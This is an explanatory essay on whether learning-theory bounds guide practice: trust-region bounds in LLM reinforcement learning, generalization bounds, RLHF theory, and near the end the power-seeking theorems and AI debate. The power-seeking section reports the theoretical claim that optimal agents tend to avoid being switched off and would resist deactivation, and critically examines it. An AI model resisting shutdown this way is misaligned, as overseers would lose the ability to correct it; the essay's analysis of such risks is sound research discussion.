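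The best fixed coefficient on the KL penalty was 3. The theoretical coefficient is about 400 after rescaling to match PPO, which averages over steps, while the bound sums them with a total weight of 100. Coefficients from 0.3 to 10 all scored between 0.62 and 0.72, so a developer had plenty of room for error, but the theoretical value is far outside that range. In the paper's example of a first update, the clipped objective peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02.

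The clipped objective, which Schulman and colleagues describe as a lower bound, bounds the surrogate from below. The paper does not bound the true performance of a PPO update.

A bound can be used for its form, meaning the quantities in it and the direction in which each one matters, or for the number it gives when those quantities are filled in. TRPO and PPO both use the form by raising the surrogate while keeping the new policy close to the old one. The first row of the table shows that keeping the policies close is worthwhile. Neither algorithm uses the number, and the limit on how far the policy can move was set by experiment.

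### The bound for a language model

In language-model training, an action is a token, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end. Developers normally set the discount factor γ to 1, which makes the bound divide by zero, as Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

But a response has a finite length T, so the proof can add up the errors over T tokens instead. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a reward between 0 and 1, so no advantage exceeds 1. The same argument as before then limits the surrogate's error to 2T(T − 1)d², where d is the largest total variation distance at any token. If k is the largest KL divergence at any token, d² is at most k/2, so the limit becomes T(T − 1)k. For 4,096 tokens and a k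 of only 10⁻⁴, this limit is 1,677, while the reward can't exceed 1.

A k of zero is hard to achieve even before the first update. Developers generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another that rounds and adds numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token's probability is 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. The program that generates responses may also be using parameters from a few updates ago.

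Most of the 1,677 comes from a loose step in the proof. To limit how much the contexts can differ by token t, the classical argument adds a distance of d for every earlier token. At the last of 4,096 tokens this gives 29, although no total variation distance can exceed 1. Li and colleagues tried several replacements. One adds the KL divergences, which sum exactly along a sequence, and converts the total to a distance only at the end. The distance at the last token is then at most 0.45, and the error summed over the response grows as T^(3/2) instead of T².

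| How the proof limits the drift in context | Growth with T | Error for 4,096 tokens and k = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Add a distance for every earlier token | T² | 1,677 |
| The same, but never more than 1 | T, once the cap applies | 113.8 |
| Add KL divergences, then convert | T^(3/2) | 35.0 |
| One KL divergence for the whole response, assumed to be 0.01 | T | 8.2 |
| One distance for the whole response, assumed to be 0.05 | T | 4.1 |

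The last row also assumes that d is at most 0.005, slightly below the limit that k alone would imply. Another bound uses the average divergence at each position and is tighter than the one in the third row when most tokens barely change.

### Testing the claim of a usable guarantee

All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any single token, which clipping doesn't control. Li and colleagues therefore propose trust region masking. The generating program stores its full probabilities for every token, the training program computes its own, and the algorithm calculates the exact KL divergence between them at each position. If the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the update. They say this allows "the first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses.

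The paper's numbers don't support that description. Its theorem guarantees an improvement when the surrogate predicts a gain larger than the error bound. In the best case in the table, the predicted gain would have to exceed 4.1. The reward is assumed to lie between 0 and 1, so no real gain can exceed 1, and the surrogate could meet the condition only by overstating the gain more than fourfold. The theorem is also unnecessary under that row's assumptions, because if the distance between the two policies over whole responses is 0.05, average reward can't change by more than 0.05 in either direction.

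The thresholds in the experiments were also far looser than 10⁻⁴. Li and colleagues masked responses at a KL divergence of 0.05 in one run and 0.1 in another. They don't report the bounds at these values, but they can be calculated from the formulas. With 4,096 tokens and a threshold of 0.05, the classical bound is about 839,000. The tighter bounds are all roughly 2,600, unless the divergence over the whole response is known to be small. At 0.1 they are about 3,700. The T^(3/2) bound falls below 1 only when the threshold is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, some 17,000 times stricter than 0.05.

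Even that would not be enough, because the theorem requires the divergence to stay under the threshold in every context the model could reach, and the algorithm checks only the responses it has sampled. Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking removes nothing when this condition holds, and that the bound doesn't apply when it fails. They recommend monitoring the share of accepted responses as a check on the condition, with 70% as a minimum, but strictly speaking a single rejected response proves that the condition is false. Even if 10,000 independently sampled responses all passed, that wouldn't prove the condition true, because up to about 3 in 10,000 of the model's responses could still violate the threshold, by the calculation for tests with no failures.

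An appendix to the paper offers a guarantee without this condition. It subtracts the share of rejected responses from the predicted gain, so rejecting one response in ten lowers the guaranteed gain by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. It also needs a separate limit on the error among accepted responses. One way to get this limit is to accept only responses in which the logarithm of every token's probability ratio stays within some τ. The resulting error limit contains the factor exp((T − t)τ) − 1. With τ = 0.01 and T = 4,096 tokens, the factor is about 6 × 10¹⁷ at the first token.

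The evidence for masking as a training method is better. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They compared token-level PPO clipping with a version that only reweighted tokens by their probability ratios. Training was less stable with clipping, as the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew and the score fell. When they masked responses with any token above 0.05, the gap stayed bounded and the score kept improving. Masking responses with an average KL divergence above 0.001 also worked. Looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed alone but worked together. These results cover only one model and one test, but they suggest that discarding badly mismatched responses can keep a run from failing.

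Masking removes long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, about 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens are kept, but only 19% of those with 16,384. Since hard problems often need long solutions, the rule may discard the examples the model could learn most from. Li and colleagues describe this bias and propose variants that correct for length.

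### Two methods that use the form of the bound

Qi and colleagues used the theory to find a fault in PPO's clipping. The bound contains the distance between two probability distributions, whereas PPO uses r, the ratio of new to old probability for the one token the model sampled. The average of |r − 1| over many samples is exactly twice the total variation distance, but a single sample can be a very poor estimate when the vocabulary is large. If a rare token goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 0.01 of the probability has moved. If a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual range, so PPO does not clip a shift of 0.19.

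Their method, DPPO, keeps PPO's one-sided rule but applies it to an estimate of the distance. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability. In most of their large runs, DPPO stopped moving a token's probability further once it had changed by more than 0.2. Qi and colleagues also prove a bound for finite responses, 2T(T − 1)d² for a reward of at most 1. With d = 0.2 and their maximum length of 16,384 tokens, the bound is about 21 million. The estimate is also never larger than the true distance, so keeping it under 0.2 doesn't keep the true distance under 0.2. A proof would need an estimate that is never smaller than the true distance.

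The theory was more useful as a guide to what goes wrong in training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve some of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach a perfect score. Methods that didn't limit how far the policy could change collapsed, even at a learning rate of about one in a million. So did methods that measured the change from probabilities recomputed by the training program. Measuring it from the policy that wrote the responses, as the bound requires, kept training stable. This also makes the recomputation unnecessary, which they estimate can cut training costs by about 25%.

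They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent a collapse. It was enough to block updates that lowered the probability of a token in a below-average response by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. The 0.5 limit did not come from a theorem, and a limit of 0.8 failed.

The second method, CPPO, uses a different feature of the same bound. In the Tencent paper *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that changing a token alters the context of every token after it. The bound therefore weights a change at token t in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. CPPO sets a stricter limit early in a response and a looser one later. It also limits the cumulative change, so the next token may change less if earlier tokens have already drifted far.

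For their largest model, Mao and colleagues raise the limit on total variation distance from 0.2 at the first token to 0.25 at the last. The corresponding weight falls from 1 to 0.8, whereas the factor T − t falls to zero. They took the direction of this change from the theory but chose its rate themselves. For a smaller model with responses of about 8,000 tokens, their formula gives a bound of about 360,000 with their settings, eight times tighter than the bound of about 2.9 million with a uniform limit.

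The comparison used four Qwen3 models. Each score is the percentage of correct answers on the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026, for the best checkpoint of each run. There are 90 problems in total, so one percentage point is about one problem.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clipping | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| Masking by largest KL divergence | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
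| Masking by average KL divergence | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| DPPO | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| CPPO | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

CPPO came first on every model, though its lead over DPPO on the smallest base model was fewer than two problems. In a more informative experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the same limits within each response but assigned them to random positions. The shuffled version did worse than the ordered one, so the benefit came at least partly from being stricter early on, as the form of the bound suggests. Showing that the bound's value is also informative would require measurements across many runs to establish that larger values go with worse runs.

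The table also gives a reason not to rely too closely on the bound's form. Every worst-case bound in Li and colleagues' paper depends on the largest divergence, and they prove that a small average doesn't guarantee a small maximum. Yet masking by the average beat masking by the maximum on all four models, and on the largest one by almost 29 points. Mao and colleagues were testing a competitor's method with the original paper's settings, and more tuning might have helped. The largest model also wrote the longest responses, up to about 16,000 tokens, and a rule that discards a response for one bad token is most likely to discard long ones. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" had made the same substitution in 2015, limiting the average KL divergence because the maximum was impractical to enforce.

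## Whether bounds predict what happens in practice

Testing whether a bound is informative requires computing it for many training runs and comparing it with the results. A bound can do well by being tight, meaning close to the number that training produced, or by ranking the runs correctly, with higher values for those that turned out worse. A developer who needs a guarantee needs a tight bound, but one who is choosing between two options only needs the right ranking.

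### Five bounds and 155 environments

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, compared five bounds on sample complexity, the number of steps an algorithm needs to find an optimal policy. These bounds depend on facts about the environment, such as its number of states, that nobody had worked out for many standard benchmarks. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program that visits every state of an environment and records what each action does there. They ran it on 155 deterministic environments (67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 small grid worlds) and called the dataset BRIDGE. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and the larger environments have tens of millions of states.

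They then trained PPO and DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, for 5 million steps in each of the 155 environments. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them and DQN in 117. The table compares the bounds with PPO's measured sample complexity in the environments it solved. A is the number of actions, T the number of steps in an episode and S the number of states. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a bound ranks the environments in the same order as the measurements. The median ratio is the factor by which a bound is too high or too low in a typical environment.

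| Bound | Formula | Rank correlation | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | T × Aᵀ / 2 | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Covering length | T × L, where L is the number of random episodes it takes to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10⁶ |
| Planning window | T² × A^W, where W is how many steps ahead the agent must look | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10⁵ |
| UCB | S × A × T | 0.26 | 20 |
| Effective horizon | T² × A^H | 0.81 | 31 |

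The UCB bound is the tightest of the five, but it ranks environments about as badly as the worst-case bound. It is named after the upper confidence bounds that some algorithms use to seek out unfamiliar states, whereas PPO explores by acting randomly. The bound's median ratio of 20 is also less impressive than it looks. If PPO's sample complexities all lay between 10,000 and 5 million steps, a guess of 220,000 for every environment would never be off by more than a factor of 23, but it couldn't be used to rank them. The planning-window bound is typically off by a factor of 110,000, but it is much more useful for predicting which of two environments will take longer.

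The effective horizon does well on both counts. It also predicts which environments PPO will fail to solve. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved environment, the solved one had the lower effective-horizon bound 92% of the time, compared with 68% for the UCB bound. None of the five bounds is strictly a bound on PPO, because each theorem concerns an algorithm other than PPO.

### How the effective horizon works

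Laidlaw and colleagues found that in 104 of the 155 environments in BRIDGE, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would give the best average result if it then acted completely at random for the rest of the episode. PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

They used this pattern to build an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each of the T steps, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, follows each one with random play, and repeats this m times. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward. This takes TAᵏm episodes of T steps each, or T²Aᵏm steps in total. Writing m as a power of A gives a total of T²A^H, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the value of H for the best choice of k and m.

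For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case bound on learning is about 10²⁵ steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. This is about 17 orders of magnitude smaller, but still more than 100 times too large, since PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

H depends on how clearly random play separates good actions from bad ones. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns a reward, H is small. It stays small even if the environment withholds all those rewards until the end of the episode, because random play continues until then. The planning window W grows to T when rewards are delayed this way, which probably contributes to its worse ranking.

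Reward shaping is a harder test because it is a choice that developers make in practice. It adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is optimal. Laidlaw and colleagues created 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds and compared the predicted change in sample complexity with the real one. For PPO, the effective horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the real changes, against 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, the planning window had the higher correlation, at 0.70 against 0.35. The effective horizon's estimate of the change was typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. The three bounds that ignore rewards always predict no change, yet they were typically off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9. Laidlaw and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping.

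A developer also can't compute the effective horizon, H, in advance without a complete table of the environment, and building one can take far more work than running PPO. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of every four-token response to one prompt would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. DQN's measured sample complexity has a rank correlation of 0.77 with PPO's, which makes it almost as good a predictor as the effective horizon. The theory also leaves out generalization, the ability to use what worked in one state in other, similar states.

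Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to environments with randomness in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They modified BRIDGE so that each step has a 25% probability of repeating the previous action. GORP relies on returning to exactly the same states, so it solved only 26 of the 155 modified environments. Their new algorithm, SQIRL, which trains a neural network to predict the results of random play, solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. SQIRL never solved an environment in which both PPO and DQN failed.

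SQIRL's sample complexity had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's, while DQN's had only 0.48. This supports the explanation of why PPO works, but it compares algorithms with each other and doesn't test the value of the bound. The team had to search for good values of k and m in each environment. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding and say the work isn't immediately useful for applications.

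### Ranking networks by their complexity

Researchers have run similar tests on generalization bounds in supervised learning, which concern how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Many of these bounds contain a measure of the network's complexity, such as the size of its weights. Even if the bound is vacuous, the measure might help a developer choose between networks.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying the usual hyperparameters, and tested how well more than 40 complexity measures predicted generalization. Some measures surprisingly failed, and several based on the size of the weights tended to rank networks in the wrong order. Measures of sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly,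 were among the best.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that the way Jiang and colleagues summarized their results can hide failures. Suppose a measure always ranks networks correctly when they differ in any of nine hyperparameters, but always incorrectly when they differ in a tenth, width. It is right 90% of the time on average, but a developer who used it to choose a width would always get the wrong answer. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore judged each measure by the kind of change on which it did worst. By that standard, none of the measures they tested did better than chance. In a smaller benchmark, *A practical generalization metric for deep networks benchmarking* (2024), most complexity measures also disagreed with the benchmark's own metric, which combines accuracy with the diversity of unseen data.

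### Non-vacuous bounds for language models

Work on language models has concentrated on tightening the bounds. A compression bound gives models with shorter descriptions a larger share of the allowed probability of failure, whereas the textbook bound gives every possible setting of the parameters an equal share. If a model takes C bits to write down, its share is roughly 2^(−C), and the term ln M in the textbook formula becomes about C ln 2. This is a simple case of PAC-Bayes theory, in which the penalty depends on how far the trained model departs from a distribution over models that the theorist fixes before seeing the data.

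Because documents are relatively scarce, the document-level bounds of 2023 required such severe compression that the models wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted tokens instead in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). To handle the dependence between tokens, they took the model's loss on each token and subtracted the average loss over all tokens that could have come next in the same context. Given the earlier text, this difference is zero on average. Azuma's inequality then limits how far the sum of the differences can drift from zero, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent data.

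The dataset for the largest models had 1.2 trillion tokens, so compressing them to two bits per parameter was enough. For Meta's LLaMA2-70B, C is about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits. Dividing C ln 2 by twice the number of tokens gives 0.04, and the square root of that, 0.20, is the complexity term. The final bound is that the model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 56% of the time. Nearly all of the other 36 or so percentage points are error on the text itself. The reward model with a bound of 197 had a tenth as many parameters, but it used eight times as many bits for each one and had less than a millionth of the data points.

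Lotfi and colleagues also bounded the loss in bits per token, where random guessing gives 14.97.

| Model | 2 bits per parameter | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

All nine bounds are non-vacuous, but they rank the models in the wrong order. The larger models have lower measured losses but higher bounds, because the complexity term grows faster than the loss falls. A developer who chose a model by its bound would pick the smallest one at the lowest precision. The same happens with OpenAI's older GPT-2 models. From the 124-million-parameter version to the 774-million-parameter version, the bound rises from 7.6 to 10.5 bits, while accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rises from 46% to 60%.

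Lotfi and colleagues report that the loss they bound has a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tests. This is a good reason to care about the loss, but the bound on it still moves in the wrong direction. The theorem also covers only new next tokens in contexts already in the data, so it gives no guarantee for new contexts. And it is about predicting ordinary text, which post-training does not try to improve. The chat versions of LLaMA2 all have worse bounds than the base models.

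### Bounds that improve with scale

The LLaMA2 bounds rise with model size partly because all the models share one dataset, so a larger model has more bits per token of data. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) instead increased the amount of data with model size. They used checkpoints from the open Pythia family, taken when each model had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation.

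They also replaced Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term in the bound then depends on the ratio of description length to data instead of its square root. In a typical case with three bits per parameter, the ratio is about 1/9. Multiplying it by 11, the loss in nats from random guessing, gives 1.2 nats per token. With the smaller terms included, the bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats on top of a training loss of about 2. Both the bound and the measured loss improve as the models grow.

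A developer still can't use this bound to decide how to divide computation between parameters and data. The allowed gap always shrinks as the number of tokens per parameter increases, and the ratio of 20 comes from experiments. Finzi and colleagues say they aim for understanding "rather than algorithmic intervention".

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter way to describe a model. A student model generates candidate batches of training text, and a teacher, which normally learns from real data, determines which candidate the student trains on. Anyone who has the student's starting point, training settings and random seed can recreate the student from the list of selections. The number of bits needed to record each selection is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it is small when the two nearly agree.

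For models trained on the compute-optimal amount of data, the whole description takes about one bit per parameter. The resulting bound is tighter than the one from 4-bit compression, even assuming that compression loses no quality, and it tightens further as models grow. But it applies to the student, while a developer would normally release the teacher. Computing it alongside training takes about 2.3 times as much computation as training alone.

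Qiu and colleagues propose using the description length to select data, because it separates learnable patterns from random detail. It also predicts that models gradually overfit when they see the same data repeatedly. Both matter for training, but a developer can check for overfitting with much less compute by measuring the loss on text held back from training.

### Comparison with a test set

A held-out test set is a strong alternative to any generalization bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives guarantees within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. To get bounds this tight, Zhu, Alur and Kang had to change how they trained the models. They first trained a teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning, then distilled it into a student whose update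 to the base model can have as few as one trainable parameter. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance, so the change that tightened the bound also made the model worse.

The formula in the paper shows why they needed such extreme compression. With 10,000 training prompts and many sampled responses to each, an update that takes 100 bits to write down adds a penalty of about 6 percentage points. An ordinary update with a million 16-bit parameters adds more than 2,000 points. Testing a finished model of any size on 10,000 new problems from the same source gives a penalty of about 1.2 points at 95% confidence. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) likewise describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

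Compression bounds are more promising when data is scarce and the thing being learned is small. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies them to the choice of a prompt, with the model's weights fixed. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies them to small adapters that turn a language model into a judge of other models' answers. A developer with few labeled examples might prefer to train on all of them and use a bound, instead of setting some aside for testing.

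### The constants in a bound on preference training

A test set can't replace theorems about the true reward, but the constants in those theorems are often as hard to measure as the reward itself. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one on the KL-regularized objective. The bound decreases as n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it.

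The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that training has access to this reward, which rules out errors from a learned reward model. Its most important assumption is feature coverage. Each response has a feature vector, and the training prompts cover some of the directions in which these vectors can point. For any response to any prompt, the part of the vector outside the covered directions must have length at most εₙ, where εₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. This is weaker than requiring the prompts to cover every direction, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic.

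The largest term in the bound is usually 2RC × √(Γ/n) × ln n × ln(2/ρ), where ρ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

| Constant | Meaning | Can a developer measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of training prompts | Yes |
| C | Greatest length of any feature vector | Yes, by rescaling the features to a fixed length |
| R | Three times the limit on the size of the true reward's weights | No, because nobody knows the true reward |
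| εₙ | Greatest length outside the covered directions | Only for a sample of prompts and responses |
| Γ | A quantity that grows when the data barely cover some direction, in the worst case over all possible training sets | No, because a developer has only one training set |

Even favorable values for the unknown constants give a large bound. Suppose C is 1, R is 3 and εₙ is zero, so that every reward lies between −1 and 1. The variances of the features in all directions then add up to at most 1. If the data cover r directions, the smallest variance among them is at most 1/r, so Γ, by its definition, is at least 24r. If a language model supplies 4,096 features and the data cover all of them, the bound with a million prompts and 95% confidence is at least about 100, although even the untrained base model can't fall short of the optimum by more than 2. The number of covered directions enters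 the bound through Γ, even though Li and colleagues call their result independent of the dimension.

Li and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, where the shortfall decreased as n^(−1/2), with n the number of prompts. This supports the rate but not the size of the bound, which would still be about 7 for 24 covered directions and a million prompts. With stochastic gradient ascent, the more realistic of the paper's two algorithms, the theorem requires n⁴ training steps to reach this rate, or 10¹⁶ for 10,000 prompts. They also warn that assuming a linear reward could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors.

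Whether a result is alarming can also depend on an unmeasured constant. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback as a channel that carries a limited amount of information about what people want. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities for what people want, and any wrong guess counts as an error. If the feedback carries at most 1 nat of information, the paper's lower bound on the error rate is about 75%. If it carries at most 6 nats, the bound falls to about 3%. Developers can't tell whether the limit matters without measuring how much information the feedback can carry.

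Feature coverage is easier to investigate, at least on a sample. A developer could take feature vectors from a hidden layer of the model and measure how much of each new prompt's vector lies outside the directions that the training prompts cover. Prompts with a large remainder would be natural candidates to add to the training set. The developer would still need to run an ablation to find out whether adding them improves the model.

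## Power-seeking and debate theorems and the structure they left out

A theorem can have a correct proof and no large constants but still be of little use to a developer, because one of its assumptions removes the hard part of the problem. Unrealistic assumptions can still lead to useful results, as with the rules for scaling learning rates that come from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. But two well-known alignment results assumed away the hard part. One, about whether AI systems would tend to seek power, assumes that they act optimally. The other is about how a person could supervise AI systems by having them debate each other, and its original version assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

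### Why most reward functions favor keeping options open

Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have each argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Critics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. It modeled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward that depends on the state, and always follows an optimal policy.

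Suppose such an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, in which the agent is off. The right door leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three other end states. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches and maximizes its average reward over time, so only the end state's reward matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right door is optimal with probability 3/4.

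The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward behind the right door. The proof takes each assignment that makes the left door optimal and swaps the left end state's reward with that of one particular end state on the right, which makes the right door optimal. Each swap produces a different assignment, so at least as many assignments favor the right door as the left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that optimal policies "tend to" do something.

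"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as the best average reward the agent could get from there on, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the left end state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction, which leads to three end states, has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. Going right therefore leads to more power, and it is optimal for most reward functions.

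The imbalance grows with the number of options. With one off state and 1,000 other end states, and random rewards as before, avoiding the off state is optimal 1,000 times in 1,001. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. They conclude that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

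### From optimal policies to trained networks

The count treats all assignments of rewards alike, but developers don't choose rewards that way. If a developer gives the off state the highest reward, the optimal agent switches itself off, which is one of the six minority cases. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. By the same count, an optimal agent tends to avoid any single end state, whether or not it is dangerous. An optimal robot tends not to stay forever in one particular corner of a room, just as it tends to avoid being off.

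There is a larger gap between the optimal policy and a trained network. The theorem doesn't include training data, a network or a learning algorithm. In RLHF, the developer doesn't aim for the policy with the highest reward, since the KL penalty keeps the model near the base model. Turner and colleagues wrote that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but expected their main conclusions to carry over. In a footnote to a later version, they also state the assumption that a reward function reasonably describes the trained agent's goals. They consider this roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and false in others.

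One critic objected that an optimal policy for a table of states is like a complete answer key, so studying it reveals little about systems that have learned a skill. Turner first argued that developers often use algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so it is worth knowing how that policy behaves even if no real agent reaches it. He later wrote that the critic had been right to call thinking about optimal policies misguided, and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his work much less influential. He still found the theorems interesting for what they implied about the goals that a system might represent internally and use for planning.

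The mathematics doesn't require the agent to be optimal. In the example with two doors, an agent that seeks the lowest reward also goes right three times in four, because the lowest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four places. The same is true of an agent that settles for any end state with an above-average reward. Moving the rewards around redirects all of these agents to different end states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) calls this property retargetability and proves similar tendencies for decision procedures that have it. These include any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

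It isn't clear how far changing the rewards can redirect a real training run. Reinforcement learning can't steer a policy toward an outcome that none of its attempts reach, however large the reward. Pretraining also makes some behaviors far more likely than others before reinforcement learning begins, so swapping the rewards of two outcomes won't necessarily swap the results. A developer could test this on a small scale by training the same model repeatedly with the rewards rearranged.

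Defenders of the theorems still draw a conditional conclusion from them. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner wrote that insofar as learned policies optimize the reward they were trained on, they tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such results can support much concern about existential risk, and in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges.

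The conditional seems right, but a developer still faces the difficult question of how closely a particular model resembles an agent that plans toward a fixed goal, which the theorem can't settle. The reward function is the only part of the theorem that a developer controls, and a result about most reward functions doesn't show whether a carefully chosen one is among them. The result is a reason to test whether models resist shutdown, but it doesn't help a developer choose λ, the training data or the learning rate.

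### How debate could help a limited judge

Supervision is a different problem, because people can compare two short answers but may be unable to tell whether a long proof or a large program is correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. In this zero-sum game, two debaters each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. The proposal relies on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

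Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to see how far debate might extend the judge's abilities. The number of steps such an algorithm takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single AI system proposes a solution and the judge only has to check it, the judge can answer the questions in NP.

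With two debaters, Alice wins under optimal play if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge agrees with her. If the number of turns can grow polynomially, questions of this form make up PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it takes exponential time. The proof is short because a standard theorem already shows that any PSPACE problem can be written as such a chain of alternating moves, in which optimal play gives the right answer.

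Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her claim into two halves that add up to seven, so at least one half must be false, and Bob picks the half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15, which has 2 |
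| 8–15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15, which has 1 |
| 12–15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15, which has none |
| 14–15 | 1 prime | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks the additions and then tests a single number. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. The tree of claims has 16 numbers at the bottom, but the debate follows only one path through it. If the tree covered all the numbers below 2²⁰⁰, the debate would take 200 rounds and still end with a single test.

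Bob has the hard job in this example, because to know which half is false, he has to know how many primes each half contains. For numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. If Bob guessed instead, and only one claim at the bottom of the tree were false, his chance of reaching it would be 1 in 2²⁰⁰. The theorem avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues did warn that their complexity arguments were "analogies only" and that experiments would have to show whether debate works with people and real models.

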